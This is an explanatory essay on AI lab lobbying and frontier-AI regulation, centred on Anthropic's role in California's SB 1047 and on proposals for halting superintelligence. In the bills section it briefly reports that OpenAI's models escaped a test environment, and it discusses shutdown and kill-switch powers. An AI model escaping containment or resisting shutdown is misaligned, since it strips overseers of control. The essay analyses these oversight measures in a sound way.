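# How safety-focused AI labs have acted on binding regulation, and what it shows about backing the most cautious lab

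## What is the lesser-evil case for a cautious AI developer, and how can lobbying test it?

A frontier AI developer, or "lab", is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the people who run these companies, and many who work for them, think the technology could kill everyone or end human control over the future. The lesser-evil case is that people who share this fear should still back the most careful developer, by working for it, investing in it or speaking up for it. The reasoning is that if frontier AI is coming anyway, it should come from the developer most likely to reduce the danger.

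The argument is awkward for pessimists about alignment, who think that getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is very hard or will not be solved in time. They would rather have a halt to frontier development, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for humanity to be able to impose one, but some pessimists doubt that the world will agree to it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) orders the fallbacks by how much political will each needs. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead over its rivals, two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. The lesser-evil case applies under Plan C, where a lot depends on which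 company is ahead. A cautious lab would be far more valuable to a pessimist if it could also help to move the world towards Plan B or Plan A by influencing the law.

### The argument and its fifth premise

Two of the fullest defences come from Anthropic employees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* in November 2025, as he moved to the company from a large grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grant-maker, made his case in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and tells listeners not to treat him as neutral. Neither man sets the argument out as a list, but with the pessimist's starting point added it comes to something like this:

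1. Companies will build frontier AI whether or not any one cautious developer takes part.
2. Nobody can count on a worldwide halt arriving in time.
3. Some developers are more careful than others, and stay so under commercial pressure.
4. A careful developer at the frontier can do useful safety work that it could not do from outside.
5. A careful developer at the frontier makes strong binding rules more likely.
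6. These gains outweigh the harm that one more competitor does by speeding up the race.

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties or court orders, unlike a promise that a company can withdraw. The lobbying record is relevant to premise 5.

The case depends heavily on the first premise. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's whole future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in the catastrophe. In his view, the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk, and the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would do it anyway. Karnofsky believes somebody would. He argues that the race is not a coordination problem, because too many of the players do not want to slow down. If Anthropic quit, he expects that its rivals would celebrate and pick up the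 investment and much of the talent, though he grants that progress would slow a little.

Someone who expects alignment to be solved could accept the conclusion based on premise 4 alone. A pessimist can't really do that, since better safety research does not help much if the research is going to fail. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made nearly the same concession. In what the company called a pessimistic scenario, where safety is "essentially unsolvable", its job would be to gather evidence that safety techniques do not work and to sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. That job is political, and Karnofsky, who is more hopeful, also sees no route to low risk without government policy that makes everyone follow the same rules.

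Carlsmith suggests that a lab could help bring such rules about by modelling good practice, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation. Karnofsky adds that much of a lab's voluntary safety work amounts to a prototype of a regulatory regime, with problems fixed before it becomes compulsory. Carlsmith also reports the objection that restraining frontier AI means restraining frontier companies, which gives those companies strong incentives to resist.

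### Which labs call themselves cautious

Anthropic makes the lesser-evil case most directly. Its founders include people who led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and it says a major reason it exists is that somebody has to do safety research on frontier systems. The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage, attributed to Anthropic, that describes the company's position as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. The comment is a weak source for the wording, but Anthropic's defenders make the same argument under their own names.

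Anthropic is the main case because premise 5 is most likely to hold there. If the lab with the strongest claim to caution has not helped to produce strong rules, another lab is unlikely to support the premise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google, are useful comparisons because they face the same bills and much the same commercial pressure. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to put humanity first. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, reckoned that it had kept perhaps 40% of its promises, and said that he felt burned. Google DeepMind also has a long record of talking about catastrophic risk, though Google often speaks for it on legislation.

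### What a law has to do before it binds anyone

A statute on frontier AI must define which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. The usual test is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the total number of elementary calculations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. Critics objected that computation gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier. A later amendment therefore added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the company rather than the model, for instance on its annual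 spending on AI research. The choice of threshold matters because a lab can praise a strict duty while asking for a threshold that leaves most of its own models out.

California matters because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. A bill ("SB" stands for Senate Bill) has to pass committees and floor votes in both houses of the legislature, which must agree on the same text. The governor can then sign it, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but this is very rare. A company has two chances to shape the outcome. While the bill is in the legislature, the company can write to the committees and ask for amendments, often in exchange for its support. An amendment can remove the bill's most important duty without changing its name or most of its press coverage. Once the bill has passed, the company can lobby the governor,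 who can only accept or reject the whole bill.

Congress can also override state laws, because under the US Constitution valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can even forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Some federal laws set a floor, like the federal minimum wage, which states may raise but not lower. Others work as a ceiling, like the federal law on airline fares, which bars states from regulating fares even to impose stricter rules. A company that calls for "one national standard" could mean either. A demanding federal AI law with floor preemption would leave stricter state laws in place, while a weak one with a ceiling would override them. Congress could also displace the state laws without replacing them.

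### Four tests of the premise

It is easy to read a lobbying record charitably or uncharitably after the fact, so it helps to fix beforehand what would count.

| Test | Question | Counts for premise 5 | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Did the lab ask for stricter rules than its rivals did? | It backed duties that rivals opposed, or asked lawmakers to toughen a bill | It took the rivals' line, or asked for weaker duties |
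| Cost | Did support cost the lab anything? | It accepted expense, delay or lost political goodwill | The rule asked only for what the lab already did, or fell mainly on others |
| Effect | Was the law stronger as a result? | A bill passed, or kept a duty, because of the lab | The law would have come out as strong or stronger without it |
| Reach | Does the rule bring a power to halt closer? | It lets an authority stop training or release, or builds what such a power would need | It stops at paperwork, or blocks stricter rules later |

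The direction of a lab's lobbying is the easiest thing to observe and the easiest to read too much into. If the rest of the industry opposes every bill, a lab can favour stricter rules than its competitors and still want very little. A lab can also defend a mild position by arguing that a stronger one would fail. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic was right not to come out for licensing, which would require official permission before training or releasing a model. He said Anthropic's support would have damaged its credibility without producing a licensing regime. He may well be right, but the same argument would excuse almost any silence, so the direction test has to go by what a lab asked for, not what it might have wanted in a friendlier Congress.

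*Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* gives the reason for a cost test in a footnote. Carlsmith lists advocacy for the right regulations and pauses among the good things Anthropic might do, but says he is wary of any story that relies on the company doing them at significant cost to its commercial success. Support that costs a lab nothing can still help a bill pass, but it doesn't distinguish a careful lab from an ordinary one or show how the lab will behave when support would cost it more. This matters more to a pessimist than to most people, because a halt is about the most expensive rule a frontier developer could face. Karnofsky's model of influence favours measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, so a record built on that model will tend to do badly on a cost test even if everyone involved is sincere.

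The test of reach will matter only to some readers. Somebody who wants moderately safer products can be content with a disclosure law, but a pessimist needs to know whether it leads to stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that it does. He says that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would have addressed the wrong things, and that the company backed disclosure laws in 2025 to gather evidence for stricter ones. By 2026 he was asking for compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Under this test, a weaker law deserves some credit if a stricter one follows and the lab does not obstruct it.

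### Which evidence deserves most weight

Labs leave several kinds of evidence, which differ in how much a company gives up by producing them. Essays and speeches are the weakest, because they don't commit anyone to a specific text and the writer can change his mind in the next one. An endorsement is better because it attaches the company's name to a particular bill, though it is worth much more before a close vote than after the outcome is clear. Requested amendments are more informative still. When a company asks to remove one clause and reword another, it shows what it objects to, and anyone can compare the text before and after.

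Draft legislation is stronger evidence than an essay because a complete draft has to settle definitions, penalties and preemption, which an essay can leave out. Spending on lobbying and elections is stronger still because the company can't use that money for anything else, though it is hard to find out what the money bought. The best evidence is how the lab behaves once a rule applies, including whether it complies promptly, looks for loopholes, sues, or does more than the law requires. This evidence is also the scarcest, because few binding rules on frontier AI were in force before 2026.

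One announcement can contain several of these. Amodei published his essay together with a legislative proposal on model testing and a promise of substantial financial backing for Anthropic's policy proposals. If the grades differ, for example because an essay asks for a power that the accompanying legislative proposal leaves out, the proposal's grade should take precedence.

### Compared with what?

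Karnofsky thinks people should judge an AI company by all its decisions, compared with those of other companies trying to succeed rather than with how a non-profit would behave. This is a fair comparison, but an incomplete one. If a lab faces the same investors and the same bill as its rivals but asks for stricter rules, the difference tells us something about the lab. But the rivals' positions can change too. Amodei says that Anthropic's peers have been adopting positions it took years earlier. If they did so because of Anthropic, the direction test would wrongly count the shrinking gap between the labs as a failure.

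So the lab's record also has to be compared with what would have happened without the lab, which nobody can observe. Carlsmith tries this for Anthropic as a whole and feels worse about a world without it, but he adds in a footnote that one has to imagine what all its current staff would be doing instead. Some might be at OpenAI, and others might be in government or at campaign groups, pushing for stricter laws than Anthropic does now. The record should also be compared with a world in which the lab exists but keeps quiet, or asks for more than it did.

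Suppose a bill contains a demanding duty. Most of the industry opposes the bill outright, while the cautious lab offers to support it if lawmakers soften the duty. They do, and the bill passes. The lab looks better than its rivals, but whether it helped depends on what would have happened to the original bill. If the original would have failed, the lab helped create a law, but if it would have passed, the lab weakened the law.

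## What regulation do pessimists about alignment want?

Most pessimists who have written down their demands want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, until someone can show how to build it safely. The proposals range from a single sentence to a fifteen-article treaty. They matter for the test of reach because judging whether a weak law brings a halt closer depends on knowing what a halt requires.

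The shortest version is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement dates from 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Steve Bannon, and many of them are not pessimists about alignment. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. For someone who thinks scientists will not reach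 such a consensus for decades, that demand would have much the same effect as a ban.

### Treaties and campaign demands

The idea of a treaty that limits computation is a few years old. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft since then comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

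| Computation used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |

The ceiling is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply, and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above it. Companies could keep running those models but could not build better ones, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that this would give up benefits from AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse.

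PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants developers to be allowed to train the largest general AI systems only if they can guarantee their safety. The rule would cover any general system that takes more than 10^25 operations to train, has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or is likely to outperform GPT-4. Frontier models are now far ahead of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the demand amounts to a stop on new frontier training. An international agency would approve large training runs and releases. PauseAI wants the United States, or California alone, to start immediately, though it doubts that any country would keep up a pause for long by itself.

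ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in several countries, gives fewer technical details. The Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence.

### The bills before Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all promised at some point to stop or delay work if safeguards fell behind.

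The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on "advanced AI development". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies that did so would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries.

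The pause would end once the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, even if no one had solved alignment. A lot would then depend on how the law defined superintelligence. The sponsors' summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some models on sale in 2026 arguably already do. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

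All of these definitions are based on what a system can do, which a developer can only test once the system exists. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate by capability, but they use computation instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Other bills are narrower. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch'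 bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna was also planning a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing more capable AI systems with little human involvement) until federal safeguards were in place.

Crowell & Moring judged in November 2026 that the new Democratic majorities would press for AI legislation, but that divided government made the outcome uncertain. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

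### What a halt needs in order to work

**Finding the chips.** Frontier training takes thousands of specialised processors, so a government that controls the processors can control the training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach a "Compute Pause Button". The MIRI draft sets its limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every larger cluster and move it into a declared site. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

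New chips are fairly easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect that sites with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

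Inspectors could use cameras, power readings and repeats of the operator's declared work to tell whether a chip at a declared site is training a new model or only running an existing one. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

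By the MIRI team's figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the banned level of training compute in under three hours. A rule requiring companies to report a training run afterwards can't stop it, so the inspectors have to approve it beforehand.

**Legal authority.** If inspectors find a forbidden training run, someone needs the legal power to stop it. The treaty would require each country to pass a law granting that power and to set penalties heavy enough to deter banned research. Of the bills in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to doing this.

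**Agreement between states.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries outside it and allow members to respond to violations with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

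Even with all of this in place, better algorithms would gradually undo the limit. The forum post *Is pausing AI possible* grants that people may one day be able to train human-level AI on a home laptop, but says this shouldn't distract anyone from pursuing a pause. A commenter guesses that a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow progress by a factor of two to four, and objects to calling that a pause. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would take two years to do 10^24 operations. After three years at that rate, the same capability would need 27 times less computation, and those 16 chips, which nobody monitors, could produce it in about four weeks. This is why the treaty also bans research into more efficient training, a ban its drafters call controversial and normally a bad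 idea.

### Ordering the rules by strength

Most laws that legislators actually debate supply only part of this.

| Kind of rule | What it supplies | What it lacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Information about developers' plans and accidents | Any power to stop them, and usually any record of chips | Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for reporting incidents |
| Audits | An outside check on that information, and people trained to do it | Power to act on what the auditors find | The FRONTIER Act's independent audits |
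| Release approval | Authority to keep a model off the market | Control over training and over use inside the company | The approvals for releases that PauseAI wants |
| Limits on internal use | Authority over models the public never sees | Chip tracking, and any hold on foreign developers | The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders |
| Compute cap | A limit on training itself, with a reason to track chips | Control over algorithms, and over other countries if the cap is national | PauseAI's line at 10^25 operations |
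| Halt | All four components, plus limits on research | Enough political support | Scher and colleagues' treaty |

Requiring approval only for release leaves a large gap for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. A company could train a dangerous model, never apply to release it, and use it internally to design the next one. Limits on internal use address this, but how well they work depends a lot on who has to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development, release or internal use, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer could carry on until the Secretary acted, whereas under an approval system it would have to wait for permission. Pessimists doubt that anyone can recognise the dangerous moment in advance, so they have good reason to prefer approval, even where an emergency power looks broader on paper.

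The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down a model that was already causing harm, a power a halt would also need, but it would not prevent the company from training a stronger one.

### Are weaker rules steps or substitutes?

Pessimists disagree about whether to support the rules higher up this table. ControlAI's leaders are wary of them. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that a ban would be so costly that politicians will feel pressure to settle for half-measures. They think only an understanding that superintelligence could kill everyone can counter that pressure, and that without it governments will adopt policies too weak to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI therefore campaigns only on extinction and does not try to stir up general dislike of AI. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a signatory of the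 2025 statement also argues for preventing superintelligence outright instead of expecting the industry to restrain itself.

Scher and colleagues are more open to partial measures. They accept that governments will not sign their treaty now but think governments might take steps towards it. In the path they sketch, the United States and China would first track chips and share limited information, then warn each other before large training runs, then test ways of checking compliance, and only then impose the ban. They do not recommend this path over others. They warn that delay makes the ban harder to enforce because chips spread and algorithms improve.

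In practice the two groups' positions are fairly close. ControlAI's British statement asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 parliamentarians had signed it by May 2026. That request is much weaker than the Canadian one, and a legislator could sign the statement and later vote against a prohibition. The groups could probably also agree on a chip register, because a halt cannot work without one. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans is a harder case, because it might reveal accidents that persuade voters to demand more, or it might let legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

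Pessimists can take only limited comfort from the history of arms control, which the MIRI team cites in favour of going step by step. The nuclear powers that signed the first test ban in 1963 left out underground explosions, partly because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union took another eleven years to agree on a size limit for underground tests, and many pessimists do not think that much time is left.

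## What did the labs do when California proposed SB 1047?

SB 1047 would have given California some power over frontier models before they hurt anyone, though it was a much weaker measure than a halt. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, was one of its three sponsors. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024 and sent it to the Assembly, the lower house. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" of the industry.

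### What the bill required

No model had reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations by July 2024. The largest training run by then, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about half that much computation, according to the law firm Foley (2024).

Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and be able to shut it down completely, stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for and prevent "critical harm". Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, as well as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack or from a model acting largely on its own.

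After training, the developer had to assess the model's risks and add safeguards before putting it to use, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an outside auditor would check its compliance. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records and be able to shut the customer's machines down.

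A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have collected developers' documents, accredited auditors, adjusted the compute threshold and advised the attorney general, who would have enforced the law in court. In the June version, the attorney general could seek a fine even if nobody had been harmed. The fine could be up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. If there was harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could also ask a court to order a shutdown or make the company delete the model. But the committee's analysts stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

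### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee before the floor vote, under the heading "Support if Amended". It promised to support the bill if lawmakers made all the changes it requested, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

Anthropic mainly wanted to replace enforcement before a catastrophe with liability afterwards. Under its proposal, every large developer would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not control its contents. The state could step in early only if a company had no protocol, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

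Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic feared that officials who had never built frontier models would make companies follow the wrong practices.

The worry is reasonable, but liability works worst for the disasters that pessimists fear most, because a company can pay damages only if it still has money and someone is left to sue it. Anthropic also expected its approach to appeal to people who doubted the danger, because they "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril. A pessimist would reply that everyone else would bear those risks too.

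### What lawmakers changed

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August and gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on enforcement. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have allowed the attorney general to seek fines from a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was weaker in one respect than Anthropic's own proposal, which would have let the state punish a company for having no protocol at all. Under the final text, that company would have faced a court order but probably no fine.

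The attorney general could still ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, mistakenly told its readers that this was now possible only after a disaster. The text contains no such limit, although the June version had tied injunctions to harm or imminent risk. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin gave the sponsors' explanation that California courts already reserve injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar was "high but reachable when truly necessary".

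Lawmakers removed the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, but kept most of its important powers. Anthropic wanted the bill to give an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, only the job of raising the compute threshold so that the law covered fewer models. Lawmakers instead told the agency to update the threshold every year, issue safety guidance and write binding rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models had to approve all of this. The board grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

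The standard of care also changed. Earlier versions required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. Anthropic had complained about this wording, and the final bill required "reasonable care" instead, which Calvin described as the most common standard in existing liability law. Lawmakers also adopted Anthropic's idea of judging that care partly by the protocol. A court would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, how well it had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of similar developers. The comparison would have put pressure on a company that fell behind its rivals, but it would have had much less effect if the whole industry was careless.

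Anthropic's other requests had mixed results:

| What Anthropic wanted | What the final bill contained | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rules on uniform pricing for models and computing power | No such rules | Granted |
| No perjury or other criminal penalties | No new criminal penalties | Granted |
| A published, edited protocol instead of one filed with the Division | A published, edited protocol, with the full version open to the attorney general | Mostly granted |
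| Clear permission for outsiders to test a model early | An exemption for "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that apply before use | Apparently granted |
| Less exact testing rules, and no full list of tests before training | A record of tests before release, detailed enough for others to repeat them | Partly granted |
| Secure storage of a few copies instead of deleting a dangerous model | No mention of deletion, but courts could order "any other relief" | Partly granted |
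| Coverage of modified models only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater | A $10 million minimum and a compute threshold | Partly granted |
| Whistleblower protection only for reports about the protocol | Protection for reporting any model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Duties for contractors, with less paperwork | Mostly refused |
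| An exemption for US military and intelligence operations, and no catch-all category of harm | No general exemption, and the same catch-all | Refused |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Identity checks | Refused |

### What the companies said about the amended bill

On 21 August Amodei sent a second letter, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anthropic (2024) called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei gave the arguments on both sides and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

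He thought the bill would make companies adopt protocols and be honest about them, and that liability would give them a reason to make the protocols work. He also thought companies like his could probably afford to comply. He rejected the usual argument for leaving the matter to Washington because he doubted that Congress would act in time. His remaining complaints were mostly about the bill's strongest provisions. He worried that audits could bring back the enforcement that Anthropic had opposed, and he called the attorney general's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach".

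This caution fits awkwardly with Amodei's own timetable, because the danger could have arrived before the rules. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". He did ask for compulsory testing in June 2026, 22 months later, close to the schedule he gave.

The rest of the industry was more hostile. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter with "OPPOSE" in its subject line. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, and that regulation should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Google and Meta had also written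 to him with concerns (Nidumolu, *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*). Meta thought the bill would make the state a bad place to develop AI.

Anthropic was much more favorable to the bill than the other three companies, even though Google's parent company was one of its investors. But it did not endorse the bill, and Newsom could have read its letter and felt free to decide either way. OpenAI's letter was much easier for him to act on because it clearly opposed the bill.

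### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, by Tech Policy Press's count, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought might give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that a large system would have to meet strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone had deployed it somewhere risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

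Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for "proactive guardrails". He did not object to enforcing rules before harm occurred, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that the law has to regulate development because the state can't enforce limits on how people use a system that was built unsafely. Most pessimists would agree, since a model that escapes human control is dangerous whatever its customers use it for. Newsom's objection about small models was stronger. A fixed compute threshold misses more of them as algorithms improve, although the bill required the agency to revise the threshold every year.

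After the veto, Wiener said the companies faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Newsom convened a group of experts to design a different framework, and Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### Did the amendments remove what mattered most?

Many people thought at the time that the amendments had weakened SB 1047. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) reported for TechCrunch that lawmakers had taken Anthropic's advice and left the state with less power over AI labs. Removing the Frontier Model Division probably did the most damage. A specialist agency would have built expertise and noticed problems early. Without it, the attorney general might have struggled to convince a judge that a model was dangerous before anything had gone wrong. It would also have been easier for a later legislature to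 give the Division stronger powers, perhaps including licensing, than to create a new agency.

Losing the fines mattered less than it seems. Under the final formula, the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, and a company that could pay for the training could probably have paid the fine. The final bill still allowed injunctions, which could have stopped a release.

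The bill also kept several other provisions that a pessimist would want. Its checks on cloud customers would have helped officials find out who was training large models, although they would not have covered a company using its own data centre. Developers would still have had to be able to shut their models down. The audit requirements became tougher, with audits starting in 2026 rather than the June version's 2028 and binding rules for auditors.

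The final bill also clearly covered models that a company used only in-house, which Foley had found unclear in the July version. It prohibited any use of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except to train or evaluate that model or to comply with the law. A developer could not legally have used such a model to design its next one, even without releasing it. The protocol also had to explain how the developer would test whether a model could help create another covered model in a dangerous way. This was an early attempt to deal with recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic had not requested it.

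The amendments therefore left the core of the bill in place, but Anthropic deserves little credit for that. It asked lawmakers to remove the customer checks, and it was still complaining about audits and injunctions in August. If lawmakers had made every change it wanted in July, the bill would have been much weaker.

### Did they make the bill better, or easier to pass?

Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and dealt with Anthropic's "core concerns", though he needed votes and so had reason to be gracious. Some of the changes did improve the bill. The earlier version required developers to give their full protocols and audit reports only to the Division. The amended version would have made them publish edited copies, so journalists, researchers and rival companies could have pointed out weaknesses. Anthropic had asked for the protocols to be public. Another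 advantage was that judges already knew how to apply the new standard of care.

It is less clear that the amendments won many people over. OpenAI opposed the bill six days after Wiener announced them, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto the next day, calling the requirements "premature". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the senator's office, gives the final Senate vote as 29–9. Opposition there had grown from one senator to nine, even though the bill was now milder in most respects. But lobbying had also grown, and the result might have been worse without the amendments.

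The Assembly matters more for judging whether Anthropic changed the outcome, because it never voted on the earlier version. The bill needed 41 votes there and got 48, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters hadn't voted for it. The Appropriations Committee could also have stopped it before it reached the floor. Anthropic's influence might have been decisive at either point, but no public evidence shows that it was.

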